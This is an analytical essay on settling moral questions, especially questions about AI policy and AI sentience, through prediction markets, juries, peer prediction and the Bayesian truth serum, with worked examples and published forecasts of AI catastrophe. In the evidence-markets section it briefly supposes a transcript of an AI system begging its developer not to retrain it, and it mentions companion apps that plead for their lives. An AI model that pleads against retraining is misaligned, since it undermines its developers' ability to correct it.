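The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that a market on whether Volodymyr Zelensky had worn a suit first resolved to "yes", then flipped to "no" after nine days of disputes. Trading reached $242 million, more than 57% of it in the last six days, when the market should already have settled. A UMA community member quoted by DL News argued that under the rules, the outcome depended on whether the media believed the outfit was a suit, and that voters' own opinion was irrelevant. But UMA had ruled in May that a similar outfit was not a suit. Voters therefore had to choose between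 the ordinary meaning of "suit", journalists' use of the word and their own precedent.

A US raid that captured Nicolás Maduro and killed 75 people led to a similar argument over whether the United States had invaded Venezuela. According to Quartz, Polymarket said the contract covered only an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela", which made the answer depend on the government's intentions. The contract's price fell below 5 cents, and some users accused Polymarket of changing the bet after the fact.

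In June 2026, the United States and Iran announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reports that Polymarket's contract required a "permanent" end to hostilities, and that nine token holders controlled half the votes on whether the agreement met that requirement. Nobody could observe in June that a peace was permanent, so the voters had to interpret the agreement or make their own forecast.

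Such disputes are rare but involve a lot of money. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, found 558 disputed events among the 140,582 listed on Polymarket by late October 2025, or about 0.4%, and those events had attracted $972 million in trading. They also gave AI models the rules of 549 disputed events and as many undisputed ones. The best model told them apart 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This suggests that most disputes arise from events that the people writing the rules did not foresee, and that more careful wording would prevent fewer disputes than one might hope.

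Once a dispute had begun, the models did much better at matching the token holders' answer. The best, DeepSeek V3.1, matched 89.6% of 259 final rulings. (The researchers told the models to use only information from before each ruling, though a web search could have turned up later reports.) An AI arbitrator might therefore be cheaper and more consistent than a vote. But the test measured agreement with the token holders, so a model that made the same mistakes as them would have scored well.

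Exchanges seem to avoid questions that are hard to settle. In *What Prediction Markets Can See*, Adegbenro (2026) scored contracts about Africa and Latin America from 0 to 4 for how easily outsiders could word and resolve them. Sports averaged 3.99 and elections 3.98, but politics and governance averaged 2.52, and security and conflict 0.67. The exchanges had listed 292 contracts on the Africa Cup of Nations football tournament and four directly about the civil war in Sudan. Adegbenro also tested whether the score predicted which of 131 major civic events got a contract. The result was in the expected direction but did not meet the standard of proof set in advance. A contract on whether something is wrong would presumably score near zero unless someone was named to judge it.

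### Choosing a welfare formula by jury

A footnote in Hanson's paper on futarchy describes one of the earliest designs for such bets and credits it to Peter McCluskey. Elected representatives would choose a large set of hypothetical comparisons between national outcomes, such as whether a country is better off with 2% more income and 500 more deaths from AI accidents. Private groups, rather than the representatives, would then propose formulas for measuring national welfare. Traders would bet on how often each formula would disagree with the choices that juries or the legislature later made in a random sample of the comparisons. The formula with the lowest expected error rate would become the official one.

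Suppose there are 1,000 cases and juries will decide 50 of them, chosen at random. A contract on each formula pays one cent for every percent of those 50 cases in which the juries disagree with the formula. The contract for a formula that counts freedom of research trades at 18 cents, and the contract for one that leaves it out trades at 28 cents, so the government uses the formula that counts it. If the juries later disagree with that formula in 11 of the 50 cases, its contract pays 22 cents. Traders don't know which 50 cases the juries will decide, so they have to consider all 1,000. Random selection makes each bet riskier, but it doesn't favour either formula.

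The proposal responds to the complaint that people can judge particular cases better than they can write down their values. A jury can decide whether a particular app is manipulative without first defining manipulation. But representatives would still have a lot of influence because they would choose the cases. If harm to foreigners would change a jury's answer in only one case out of twenty, a formula that ignored foreigners would lose at most five percentage points.

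### Forecasting a researcher's conclusions

One experiment tested whether a crowd can predict an expert's judgment when the expert will check only some of the questions. The expert was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking the claims in books. She picked ten claims related to the Industrial Revolution from *The Unbound Prometheus*. One was that Britain's pre-industrial legal climate favoured industrialisation more than continental Europe's did. These were historical claims, so the experiment does not show whether people can predict moral verdicts. But many of the claims, like the one about legal climates, have no official answer, so a bet on them needs a judge.

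*[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes the procedure. Van Nostrand spent three minutes on each of ten claims and recorded a first estimate of how likely it was to be accurate. Forecasters then predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research. The organisers paid them more the further their forecasts beat the group's combined forecast. The organisers then drew eight of the claims at random, and she spent six hours researching them. Nobody knew beforehand which claims she would check, so forecasters had a reason to work on all ten.

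The 19 forecasters came from a mailing list for people interested in forecasting. Their average forecast scored −0.5 on a logarithmic scoring rule where zero is perfect, roughly the score for giving a 70% chance to something that then happens. Van Nostrand's own three-minute estimates scored about −4, roughly the score for giving such an event a 5% chance. A group of paid online workers did about as badly, though the organisers had not told them whose conclusions they were predicting.

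The forecasters' success may owe less to knowledge of history than these scores suggest. Most of the improvement came from the first two forecasts on each claim, and the organisers think much of it may have come from making overconfident initial estimates less certain.

Counting the value of everyone's time, an answer from the forecasters cost 20% more than one from Van Nostrand. Each dollar spent on the forecasters bought about 72% as much information as a dollar spent on her, which suggests that each of their answers supplied about 86% as much information as hers (1.2 × 0.72). The forecasters could still be worth the extra cost if she were too busy to answer, because a crowd can work on a hundred claims at once.

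The organisers also tested whether the judge's answers were consistent. Van Nostrand spent three more hours on each of two claims, and a week later she reread her notes on the others and answered again. Her answers were highly consistent. This matters for any bet on a verdict, because if the judge would answer differently a week later, forecasters have little to predict and other people have little reason to care about the result.

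### Deep Funding's jurors

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, generalised the idea in 2024 under the name "distilled human judgment". As Kleros' *16 Movies, 1 Judge, and a Prediction Market* explains, an organisation starts with a slow and expensive way of making good decisions, such as a jury. It opens markets on what the jury would decide in each case, has the jury decide only a few of them, and uses the market prices to decide the rest.

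Deep Funding uses this method to fund the open-source software that Ethereum relies on. Jurors compare two projects and judge which is more valuable to Ethereum and by how much. In the original version, described in the forum post *Deep Funding*, developers submitted models that gave every project a weight. The models that most closely matched the jurors' judgments on a subset of projects set the weights for all of them. The organisers have since switched to a prediction market, in which model builders trade on their estimates.

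Collecting the jurors' judgments has been slow. According to *Lessons from Building Verdict*, the first phase produced about 650 comparisons from 45 jurors in roughly nine months, or about 14 each. A later round, run through the funding platform Gitcoin, has $350,000 to distribute. According to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, the winning model from the trial picked the top 80 of 201 candidate projects. After some exclusions and additions, 98 projects took part, and the same model supplied the market's starting odds. A model that won by agreeing with earlier jurors therefore helped determine which projects later jurors would see.

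Such a contest rewards entrants for predicting the jurors' verdict. The app jurors use fills in suggested weights before they start. One entrant, Anas, reasoned in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* that most jurors would change only a few of these, and so treated the suggestions as the best available clue to the final answer. This strategy is sensible, and it would work even if the suggestions were wrong.

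David Gasquez, in notes also titled *Deep Funding*, objects that nobody checks how good the weights are once the process has set them. Gasquez also asks why the organisers don't skip the market and divide the money directly according to the jurors' comparisons. This second objection is strong for a list of 98 projects, because linking them all takes only 97 well-chosen comparisons and the first-phase jurors made more than six times that many. A market makes more sense for a list too long for jurors to cover. Deep Funding's results so far are better evidence about how to run a jury than about whether the money reaches the projects that deserve it.

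### Sixteen films and one judge

Kleros, which runs an online court with randomly selected jurors, tried the method on a question of taste. In March 2026 it opened markets on how its co-founder Clément Lesaege would rate 16 films. The rating was a percentile, so a score of 65 meant he liked the film better than 65% of the films he had rated on the website Criticker. He would watch only five: the three with the highest market estimates, one drawn at random and one of his own choice. Bets on the other 11 would bring neither profit nor loss.

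Kleros' *What the First Foresight Experiment Taught Us About Predicting Clément's Movie Taste* gives an example of how the bets pay. A trader buys ten UP tokens on *Demolition Man* at 55 cents each, for $5.50. Each token pays Lesaege's score divided by 100, in dollars. He gave the film 76, so the trader receives $7.60, a profit of $2.10. By the same rule, ten UP tokens on *Alien* at 70 cents each would have cost $7 and paid $2.30, because he gave that film 23.

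The market had 113 traders, and its estimates were poor.

| Film | How it was chosen | Market | Criticker users | Lesaege |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Angry Men | Market's top three | 71 | 79 | 27 |
| Alien | Market's top three | 70 | 86 | 23 |
| Bacurau | Market's top three | 67 | 62 | 30 |
| Judge Dredd | At random | 54 | 24 | 37 |
| Demolition Man | By Lesaege | 61 | 46 | 76 |

The market was off by 32 points on average, compared with 38 for the general ratings on Criticker. Kleros calls this a real signal that traders had learned something about Lesaege's taste. The evidence for that is thin, because there were only five films and the market was closer on only three of them. Guessing 50 for every film would have been off by about 22 points on average. The market also ranked the two films he liked least at the top and his favourite fourth. The average film was 2.4 places from its correct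 rank, the largest error possible with five films, whereas a random order would average 1.6.

Part of the explanation is that Lesaege tends to remember and rate films he liked, so each new film was compared with an unusually good set. The way films were chosen also made the market look worse. The three highest estimates out of 16 are likely to include some that are too high, for the same reason that searching for the best-scoring policy finds policies with inflated scores. Only one film was chosen at random as a check, and the market's estimate for it was off by 17 points. A bet on a film outside the top three would count only if it was picked at random or by Lesaege, so traders had less reason to correct an estimate that was too low.

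The best predictor was Lesaege's own ChatGPT account, which remembered his preferences and past ratings. It was off by 19 points on average, compared with about 42 for ChatGPT without that memory. For predicting Lesaege's judgments, a record of his earlier ones was apparently more useful than a hundred traders.

### Forecasting what the public will value

The judge could also be the public at a later date. Ghenis (2026), in *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, tested whether AI models can predict how Americans will answer the General Social Survey, which has run since 1972. For each of 16 questions, on subjects such as abortion, the death penalty and trust in other people, Ghenis gave the model the percentages from past surveys and had it predict a later one.

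GPT-3.5 received data up to 2010 and predicted the answers to 16 questions for 2024. Its predictions were off by 6.4 percentage points on average, compared with 9.2 for assuming no change since 2010. It got the direction of change right on 14 questions. On the other two, it predicted a slight fall in opposition to the death penalty, which rose by eight points, and a slight rise in the share of people calling themselves liberal, which did not change. But its training data ran to September 2021, so that data may have included information about much of the change it was predicting.

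A test on GPT-4o avoided that problem, because the model's training data ended in October 2023, before the 2024 survey took place. The share of Americans who said same-sex relations are "not wrong at all" had risen from 11% in 1973 to 62% in 2021. GPT-4o predicted 69% for 2024, with a 90% chance that the figure would be between 66% and 72%. The actual figure was 55%, so the prediction was off by 14 points, while a forecast of no change since 2021 would have been off by 7. The model also predicted that 73% would support legalising marijuana, and about 68% did.

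Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may do better. The mistake is still instructive, because extending a trend is the obvious way to forecast values, and it fails when opinion changes direction. Some of the fall may also come from a change in the survey, which used face-to-face interviews until 2020 and mostly online questionnaires by 2024. People may answer a sensitive question more frankly online. The payout of a contract on the public's values in 2040 would therefore also depend on how the survey was conducted.

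### What the price measures

Suppose a citizens' jury will hear a month of evidence next year and then vote on whether it is wrong to train AI systems that may be sentient. A contract that pays $1 if the jury votes yes trades at 90 cents. Whether this forecast of the vote is also evidence that such training is wrong depends on what one thinks moral claims are.

Moral realists, who hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks about them, can treat the jury's verdict as fallible evidence. Suppose traders put the chance that the jury will call the training wrong at 90%, and juries are right four times in five, whichever way they vote. The chance that the training is wrong is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. Even if traders were certain of the verdict, the chance would be only 80%. Better forecasting can improve the estimate of what the jury will say, but it can't make the jury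 more reliable. Nobody can measure that reliability by checking past verdicts, because there is no established set of correct moral answers to compare them with. A realist would need some other reason to trust the jury, such as evidence that its members understood the facts and had nothing to gain.

Anti-realists deny that such independent truths exist, but they disagree about what moral claims are. Some think that "wrong" means something like "against the standards of my society". For them, a good survey of that society could settle the contract properly, and the price would be a probability that the claim is true. The same contract could properly pay out in one country and not in another. Others think that moral claims express attitudes, much as cheering and booing do. On that view, there is no moral truth for the price to estimate. The price might still help identify a policy that most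 people will tolerate, but it gives someone who disagrees with the jury no reason to change their mind.

Defenders of idealised reflection hold that the right answer is the one people would reach if they knew all the relevant facts and could think for as long as they needed, free from pressure. They have the most to gain from these markets, because a jury's verdict after a month of hearings is closer to that ideal than an opinion poll. No real jury finishes reflecting, but organisers could look for a trend by convening separate juries for a day, a week and a month, and opening a market on each. Prices of 55, 64 and 70 cents would suggest that juries are more likely to condemn the practice the longer they reflect. The extra hours that Van Nostrand spent on two of her claims were a small test of this kind. However, a trend could still reverse after a year, and juries in different cultures might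 move further apart the longer they thought.

Ghenis suggests directly forecasting what people would value if they had material abundance, good information and time to deliberate. As a rough clue, 67% of the richest quarter of Americans said in 2024 that same-sex relations are not wrong at all, compared with 43% of the poorest quarter. But richer people differ from poorer people in many other ways, including education, so the gap does not show how wealth would change everyone's values. Nobody could score such a forecast either, since the conditions may never arise. Ghenis accepts that choosing the conditions is a political decision, and wants the forecasts to inform democratic debate but have no authority of their own.

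### Who should be the judge

Lesaege was the right judge of which films Lesaege would enjoy, and a donor can appoint jurors to help decide how to spend the donor's money. Nobody has comparable authority to judge, or to choose who judges, whether companies may train AI systems that might suffer. The people most affected by that decision would include developers, patients and future users, and the AI systems themselves might have the most at stake.

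The choice of judge can determine the market's answer. Contracts on the same claim might trade at 25 cents if a panel of AI engineers will judge it, 40 cents if a random group of citizens will, and 85 cents if a panel of animal-welfare researchers will. Each price could be an accurate forecast of that group's verdict. An official who published only one price would be choosing whose verdict counts, which is the most important decision, without appearing to. Publishing all three is better because readers can see that the answer depends on the judge. Combining them into one number would require deciding how much weight each group gets, and no market can supply those weights.

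The payments also hide disagreement, because forecasters earn money by predicting the verdict even when they think it is mistaken. *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* proposes asking forecasters for their own opinion as well as their prediction of the judge's. Someone who predicts the judge well and still disagrees probably understands the judge's reasoning and has found a problem with it, so the judge should want to hear from them. This seems right for factual claims. On a moral question, the forecaster may understand the judge perfectly and simply have different values, but it is still useful to know how many of the best forecasters think the likely verdict is wrong.

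### When the price affects the verdict

The forecasters who predicted Van Nostrand's conclusions also helped her reach them. Before she started work, the organisers gave her the sources and facts from the forecasters' comments but removed their probabilities and opinions. After reaching her conclusions, she could read everything and change her answers, but she never did. The organisers still warn of a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the forecasters had influenced which evidence she saw.

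A bigger problem arises if the jury can see the market price. Suppose a jury deciding on its own would have a 40% chance of condemning the training of possibly sentient AI. But there is also a 30% chance that it will follow the market because the question is hard, condemning if the price is above 50 cents and acquitting if it is below. If traders expect the price to be above 50 cents, the chance of condemnation is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 = 58%, so the correct price is 58 cents. If they expect it to be below, the chance is 0.7 × 0.4 = 28%, so the correct price is 28 cents. The market would be accurate at either price, and its accuracy would look like evidence that traders understood the moral question.

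Organisers can keep a small jury from seeing the market price, as courts try to keep jurors from seeing news reports, and it also helps to choose jurors who do not know a market exists. Neither is possible when the public in 2040 gives the verdict. By then, people would have had years to read the market's forecast that future people would condemn a practice, and some would have taken the forecast as a reason to condemn it themselves.

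### When AI changes the people who judge

A verdict far in the future is attractive for AI policy because people in 2046 will probably know much more about whether today's systems were sentient and what people gave up by being careful. But the companies whose conduct they judge may also have shaped their opinions. If developers train chatbots to say that they feel nothing, people who grow up talking to them every day may come to find the question of sentience silly. They may instead become convinced that AI systems suffer, whether or not they do, if developers sell companions that plead for their lives. Traders would have to predict these changes in opinion, so the market price would reflect them even if nobody thought they were improvements.

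A policy can also change the values of the people who later judge it. Suppose traders expect that if governments permit the training of possibly sentient AI, 70% of people in 2046 will say this was right, because they will have grown up with such systems and depend on them. If governments ban it, traders expect 70% to say the ban was right, because they will see such training much as people now see cruelty to animals. Both forecasts may be accurate, but together they give a legislature no reason to choose either policy. Hanson's veto markets, which pay according to next year's definition of welfare, have a milder form of this problem because values have less time to change.

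Paying bets by the values people hold today would rule out learning from experience. Ideally, the verdict would come from later people whose views had changed only for good reasons, such as new evidence about AI or arguments that today's citizens would also find convincing. Someone would have to judge which changes in opinion between now and 2046 met that standard. That is another moral question, and a company that had spent those twenty years talking to the public through its products would have a strong interest in the answer.

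## Rewarding honest answers when no outcome can be checked

People who distrust a jury will also distrust the price of a contract that pays on its verdict. Peer prediction methods don't need a jury. An organiser asks many people the same question and pays each of them according to how their answer compares with everyone else's. If the payments are well designed, people expect to earn the most by answering honestly, even though nobody ever learns the right answer.

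The simplest scheme pays people for agreeing. In 2004 von Ahn and Dabbish built a computer game in which two strangers labelled the same picture and scored if their labels matched. Lehmann (2024) points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that a player who recognises an Iberian lynx should type "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. On a moral question, people would earn most by guessing the majority view. Someone who thinks that only 20% of the public share their objection to training possibly sentient AI could raise their chance of a match from 20% to 80% by claiming not to object.

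Miller and colleagues proposed a better scheme in 2005, which treats each answer as a forecast of another person's answer. Suppose reviewers have to say whether a companion app is manipulative. Half of such apps are, each reviewer has an 80% chance of forming the right impression, and everyone knows both figures. A reviewer who thinks the app is manipulative should put the chance of being right at 80%, and the chance that another reviewer will call it manipulative at 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. A reviewer who thinks it isn't manipulative should put the chance that another reviewer will call it manipulative at 32%. The organiser therefore uses the Brier score to grade the answer "manipulative" as a 68% forecast that another reviewer will say the same, and "not manipulative" as a 32% forecast that another reviewer will say "manipulative". A reviewer who thinks the app is manipulative expects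 a penalty of 0.44 for saying so and 0.69 for denying it, as long as the other reviewers are honest.

But if all the reviewers agree to call every app manipulative, the penalty falls to 0.20 each. Gao and colleagues found in 2014 that people discover this kind of trick quickly. According to Lehmann, their participants played a simple version of the game over many rounds, could see what each combination of answers would pay, and settled on dishonest answers that paid more. People who got a flat fee were more truthful. The experiment made cheating easy, and honesty took no effort, which favored the flat fee. Still, it shows that a badly chosen reward can make people less honest than a flat fee would.

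### The Bayesian truth serum

The organiser in the app example had to know how common manipulative apps are and how reliable the reviewers are. Drazen Prelec of MIT published a method in 2004, the Bayesian truth serum, that needs neither figure. Each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what share of respondents will choose each answer. An answer then earns

ln(actual share ÷ average predicted share),

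where the average is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. Answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted score well.

Suppose 60% of respondents call a practice wrong, and everyone had predicted that 50% would. Respondents who called it wrong score ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.18, and the others score ln(0.4/0.5) = −0.22. The full method also scores the predictions, by multiplying each answer's actual share by ln(predicted share ÷ actual share) and adding up the results. A perfect prediction scores zero, and any other prediction scores less. Here everyone loses 0.02, for totals of 0.16 and −0.24. If the two parts count equally, as they do here, the totals always add up to zero across all respondents, so the scoring only moves money between them.

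Honest answers score higher because people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, give the example of tax deductions. People who exaggerate theirs tend to think the habit is more common than honest taxpayers do. The same reasoning gives a moral minority an incentive to answer honestly. Suppose people who object to training possibly sentient AI estimate that 20% of the public object, while everyone else estimates 10%. An objector who knows this expects the average prediction to be about 11.5%, since most respondents are not objectors. Admitting the objection should then score ln(0.20/0.115) = 0.55, while hiding it should score ln(0.80/0.879) = −0.09. People who don't object also expect to score slightly higher by saying so.

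### Whether the truth serum makes people honest

Nobody can check directly whether people have stated their real opinions, so Weaver and Prelec tested the method on a question whose answers they could check. They showed 133 people a list of names and terms from fields such as science and philosophy and asked which ones they recognised. A third of the items were invented. Some participants, the truth serum group, were told that a new scoring method rewarded honesty and that the top third of scorers would each get $25. Others were simply asked to be honest, and a random third of them got $25. The truth serum group claimed to recognise fewer invented items and about as many real ones, even when the researchers also offered ten cents for every item people said they recognised.

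A later experiment in the series asked people how much of their earnings they would give away. People who had to follow through gave 44%. People answering hypothetically said 77% without the truth serum and 47% with it. In a similar study by Barrage and Lee, 40% of people voted for a donation when it was real. When it was hypothetical, 81% voted for it without the truth serum and 66% with it.

Lehmann argues that most of these experiments tested the effect of a promise rather than the formula itself. The researchers told participants that honesty would maximise their score but didn't explain how, so the promise alone could have produced the effect. He calls this the "intimidation method" and considers it effective but potentially deceptive, because honesty is only guaranteed to maximise a participant's score if everyone else is honest and the theory's other assumptions hold. There is less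 evidence for the formula itself. In one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, participants got no explanation but saw their scores change as they went along, and they claimed to recognise fewer invented items as the survey progressed.

Baillon and colleagues more directly tested a related method called peer betting, in which participants bet on how many other people will give a certain answer. They explained the payments to participants in full. In a task with a known answer, people who bet on their peers worked harder to gather information than people paid a flat fee, but not as hard as people who bet on the answer itself. In a second study, peer betting raised the number of people who admitted breaking infectious-disease safety guidance by 10%.

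The evidence closest to moral questions is mixed. Schoenegger told one group of participants that the truth serum would reward honesty and paid another group a fixed amount. Their answers differed significantly on four of seven philosophical questions. A follow-up with different questions found no effect. The differences in the first study also could not show which group was more honest.

### Predicting another group's forecast

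For questions that nobody can resolve, *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method of the same name that compares groups rather than individuals. The organiser divides forecasters into teams and rewards each team for how close its median forecast is to another team's. The blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why this might favour accuracy. Teams that can't communicate need an obvious answer to converge on, and if each expects the others to try to be accurate, the most obvious answer is the best estimate of the truth.

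In the main test, 1,284 people recruited online each made ten forecasts. The researchers paid one group for accuracy and another for matching the forecasts of superforecasters, and gave a third no reward for accuracy. Those paid to match superforecasters were about as accurate as those paid for accuracy, took as much time and consulted as many sources. Both groups did better than the third.

Lehmann notes that this setting is easier than the one the proposal describes. The participants knew they were predicting unusually skilled forecasters, whom the researchers were scoring against real outcomes. Two ordinary teams that predict each other have no such link to the facts. In a second study, which was closer to the proposal, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how many COVID-19 deaths various policies would prevent, and their medians were fairly similar.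 But nobody could observe the true effects, so similar medians don't show that either team was right. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) nonetheless recommends the method for questions about human extinction.

When two teams estimate a policy's effect on deaths, they can both aim at a true number. If they instead had to predict each other's median answer to how wrong it is to train possibly sentient AI, they might both settle on an obvious reference point, such as existing law or the latest opinion poll. Their answers could match closely without either team having thought about the ethics.

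### Markets settled by their last trader

A market can also use its own later prices to settle earlier bets. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023), traders arrive one at a time, see all earlier reports, and state a probability. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability. When it closes, the last report takes the place of the outcome, and earlier traders earn money if they moved the forecast toward it.

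Suppose the forecast stands at 50% and a trader raises it to 60%. If the final report is 70%, the trader earns 0.7 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.4/0.5) = 0.06. If it is 30%, the trader loses 0.10. Nobody knows in advance who will make the final report. Srinivasan and colleagues consider it a reasonable substitute for the truth because the last trader has seen everyone else's reports and has some information of their own.

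A trader near the end could still profit by misleading the few people who come after. The organiser therefore pays the last several traders a flat fee, so that every trader with money at stake is followed by many others. The number needed depends on how much each trader knows. If each trader's private information is right 80% of the time, the paper's formula guarantees that 21 further traders will bring the final report, on average, within one percentage point of what an earlier trader honestly believes. If the information is right only 60% of the time, the same guarantee requires 149.

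Srinivasan and colleagues proved that honesty is then each trader's best strategy if everyone else is honest, but they did not test the design on people. Experiments with simpler versions, which settle bets at the closing price, provide little evidence. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, worried that traders in such a market might try to guess what everyone else will guess, as in Keynes's beauty contest. They suggested that traders would instead take the question at face value, because its content is the only thing they can all be sure of having in common. Trading in their experiment was consistent with this, but it had only six participants.

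A larger trial, Ahlstrom-Vij's *Self-resolving Information Markets*, had online participants estimate the share of black balls in an urn. Markets that settled at their own price were as accurate as ordinary ones. However, Lehmann reports that very few participants passed a comprehension check, so they may not have noticed the difference between the two kinds of market. In an earlier experiment by Slamka and colleagues with 78 people, the self-resolving markets did slightly worse than an ordinary one, and no better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

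### Can people with different values share a prior?

The proofs for these methods generally assume that participants have a common prior, meaning that before receiving any private information, they would all give the same probabilities to the possible answers and to what other people might know. Any disagreement then comes from differences in information. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that once two such people know each other's probabilities, and each knows that the other knows theirs, the two probabilities must be equal.

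Moral disagreement often doesn't work that way. In *Carroll Mechanisms*, Brown and McCormick explore markets that would reward people for revealing their reasons. They run into the problem with the claim that school should start at 9 am. No event can settle that claim, so they consider using a self-resolving market and imagine two groups of traders with different priors. The groups couldn't simply ignore each other's reports. If the last trader came from the first group, that group's prior would determine what everyone in the second group earned. The second group would then have a reason to misreport its beliefs, so honesty would no longer be a stable strategy.

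For example, suppose one group would report a 90% chance that training possibly sentient AI is wrong, and the other a 20% chance, whatever the other side reports. If there is a 60% chance that the last trader belongs to the first group and answers honestly, the expected final report is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 20% = 62%. Everyone whose pay depends on that report does best to say 62%, even though neither group believes it. Brown and McCormick suggest that such a market might amount to a vote weighted by money. They also consider settling bets only when the last few prices are close together, which would leave bets on the most divisive moral questions unsettled.

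*Collective intelligence in science* (2026) proposes a market in which traders would not need to know in advance how everyone's information fits together. They would explain their evidence in a chat and bet play money. A random draw would then settle the bets, with the closing price as the probability of "yes". This could help people who disagree because they have read different studies, but it would do less for those who have read the same studies and care about different things. The argument that traders would behave honestly is not yet fully formal.

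The truth serum can handle different values more easily, because its prior is about how many people hold each opinion. Someone who thinks that only suffering matters and someone who thinks that only human beings count may start with the same beliefs about public opinion. Each then treats their own view as a small piece of evidence about public opinion. Neither has to accept that there is a moral fact they both perceive imperfectly. The app example assumed that there was such a fact, which Lehmann doubts for parts of philosophy.

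Even so, respondents need similar beliefs about one another. Suppose an AI researcher who objects to the training knows from polls that only 10% of people object, but expects everyone who doesn't object to guess 30%. The average prediction will then be about 27%. The researcher expects to score −0.99 for admitting the objection and 0.23 for hiding it, so the truth serum rewards lying. Weaver and Prelec acknowledge that the predictions of people who share an opinion vary considerably, although in theory they should be identical. The scores can also make no sense as a reward for honesty or knowledge. In a study of energy prices that Lehmann criticises, experts who forecast that Australian oil prices would rise by 11% to 25%, or by more than 50%, would have scored well, but those who forecast a rise between those ranges would have scored badly.

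Self-resolving markets are also designed on the assumption that, given the true answer, each trader's information is independent of everyone else's. Moral opinions tend to come from shared sources such as religions, schools and news reports. A hundred traders who learned their view of AI sentience from the same chatbot would provide little more information than one would, but the market would count their agreement as a hundred separate pieces of evidence.

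Respondents can also coordinate. If everyone in a truth serum survey gives the same answer and predicts that everyone will, everyone scores zero. Honest respondents also average zero when both parts of the score count equally, so a group loses nothing by agreeing on an answer beforehand. Srinivasan and colleagues' market also pays nothing when everyone repeats the same forecast, but honest traders can expect to earn more than that. On moral questions, people may not need to agree beforehand, because they usually know which answer is considered respectable.

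### Settling a question with evidence

Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, try to avoid settling bets by opinion. Their main example is a market on which of two language models is better at a task. Traders can bet on a model, submit test questions, or do both. Once enough questions have come in, the market draws a winner at random, with odds favouring the model that answered more of them correctly. At one possible setting, a model that got 80% right would have an 88% chance of beating one that got 60%.

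This could improve the factual side of a moral debate. People could submit studies of whether a companion app makes users lonelier, for example, and anyone could inspect them afterwards. But the design requires each piece of evidence to count for or against each answer. For test questions, that only means checking whether the model got them right. A transcript of an AI system begging its developer not to retrain it is harder to classify, because one person may count it as evidence that the training is wrong while another sees only imitation of human writing. Hossain and colleagues conclude that peer prediction is unsuitable for checking submissions, because the people doing the checking may also have bets. They would have an AI model check submissions and let traders stake money to challenge its decisions, which would make the AI model the judge of what counts as evidence on a moral question.

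### What honest answers would be worth to a regulator

The truth serum scores an answer by comparing the share of people who gave it with the share people predicted would give it, so whether the answer is right doesn't affect its score. Prelec and others later used the same comparison to pick out correct answers, on the theory that an answer more popular than people predicted reflects knowledge that only some of them have. This method beat majority voting in their tests on factual questions, but did not beat it significantly in a later study by Wilkening and colleagues. On a moral question, an unexpectedly popular answer may only show that people misjudged what others think.

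An AI regulator could still use that information. If 60% of engineers at AI companies privately think a training practice is wrong, but they all believe only half of their colleagues agree, a rule against it may meet less resistance than anyone in the industry expects. The truth serum might also improve answers about what people would give up. People asked how many months they would wait for a safer model may answer as generously as those who said they would give away 77% of their earnings. If the method brought their answers closer to what they would really accept, the regulator could set the weight on delay more accurately, though it would still have to decide whose answers to count.

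The regulator should publish such results as a distribution of opinion, broken down by group, not as a probability that the practice is wrong. *Save 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) similarly recommends labelling forecast scores based on peer assessment as provisional and keeping them separate from scores checked against facts.

The theory also assumes that respondents care only about their payment, not about how their answers are used. An engineer whose bonus depends on releasing a model could gain or lose much more from a new rule than from a $25 prize. Anonymity would at least make it safer to criticise an employer, and anonymous respondents can still be rewarded. When John and colleagues surveyed psychologists about dubious research practices, they kept the answers anonymous and paid the truth serum rewards to charities on the respondents' behalf. Slightly more psychologists admitted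 to the practices with the truth serum than without it.

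## Forecasts of AI catastrophe and AI moral status

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a large trial of reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022, and 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated the chances of various disasters, including an AI catastrophe. Some forecasts extended to 2100, too far away to pay participants based on the outcome, so the institute used reciprocal scoring for every date after 2030. It also gave prizes for well-argued reasons.

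Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median forecasts. Catastrophe here means AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people are left.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
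| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' figure for extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. Suppose a policy would halve the risk and cost the world $1 trillion. With eight billion people alive, it would prevent about 15 million deaths on average by the superforecasters' figure, at $66,000 each, or 120 million by the experts' figure, at $8,300 each. But if extinction would come close to 2100, discounting future deaths at 3% a year raises the cost per death prevented about ninefold, so discounting matters as much as the choice of forecaster. Whether to count the generations who would never be born can matter as much.

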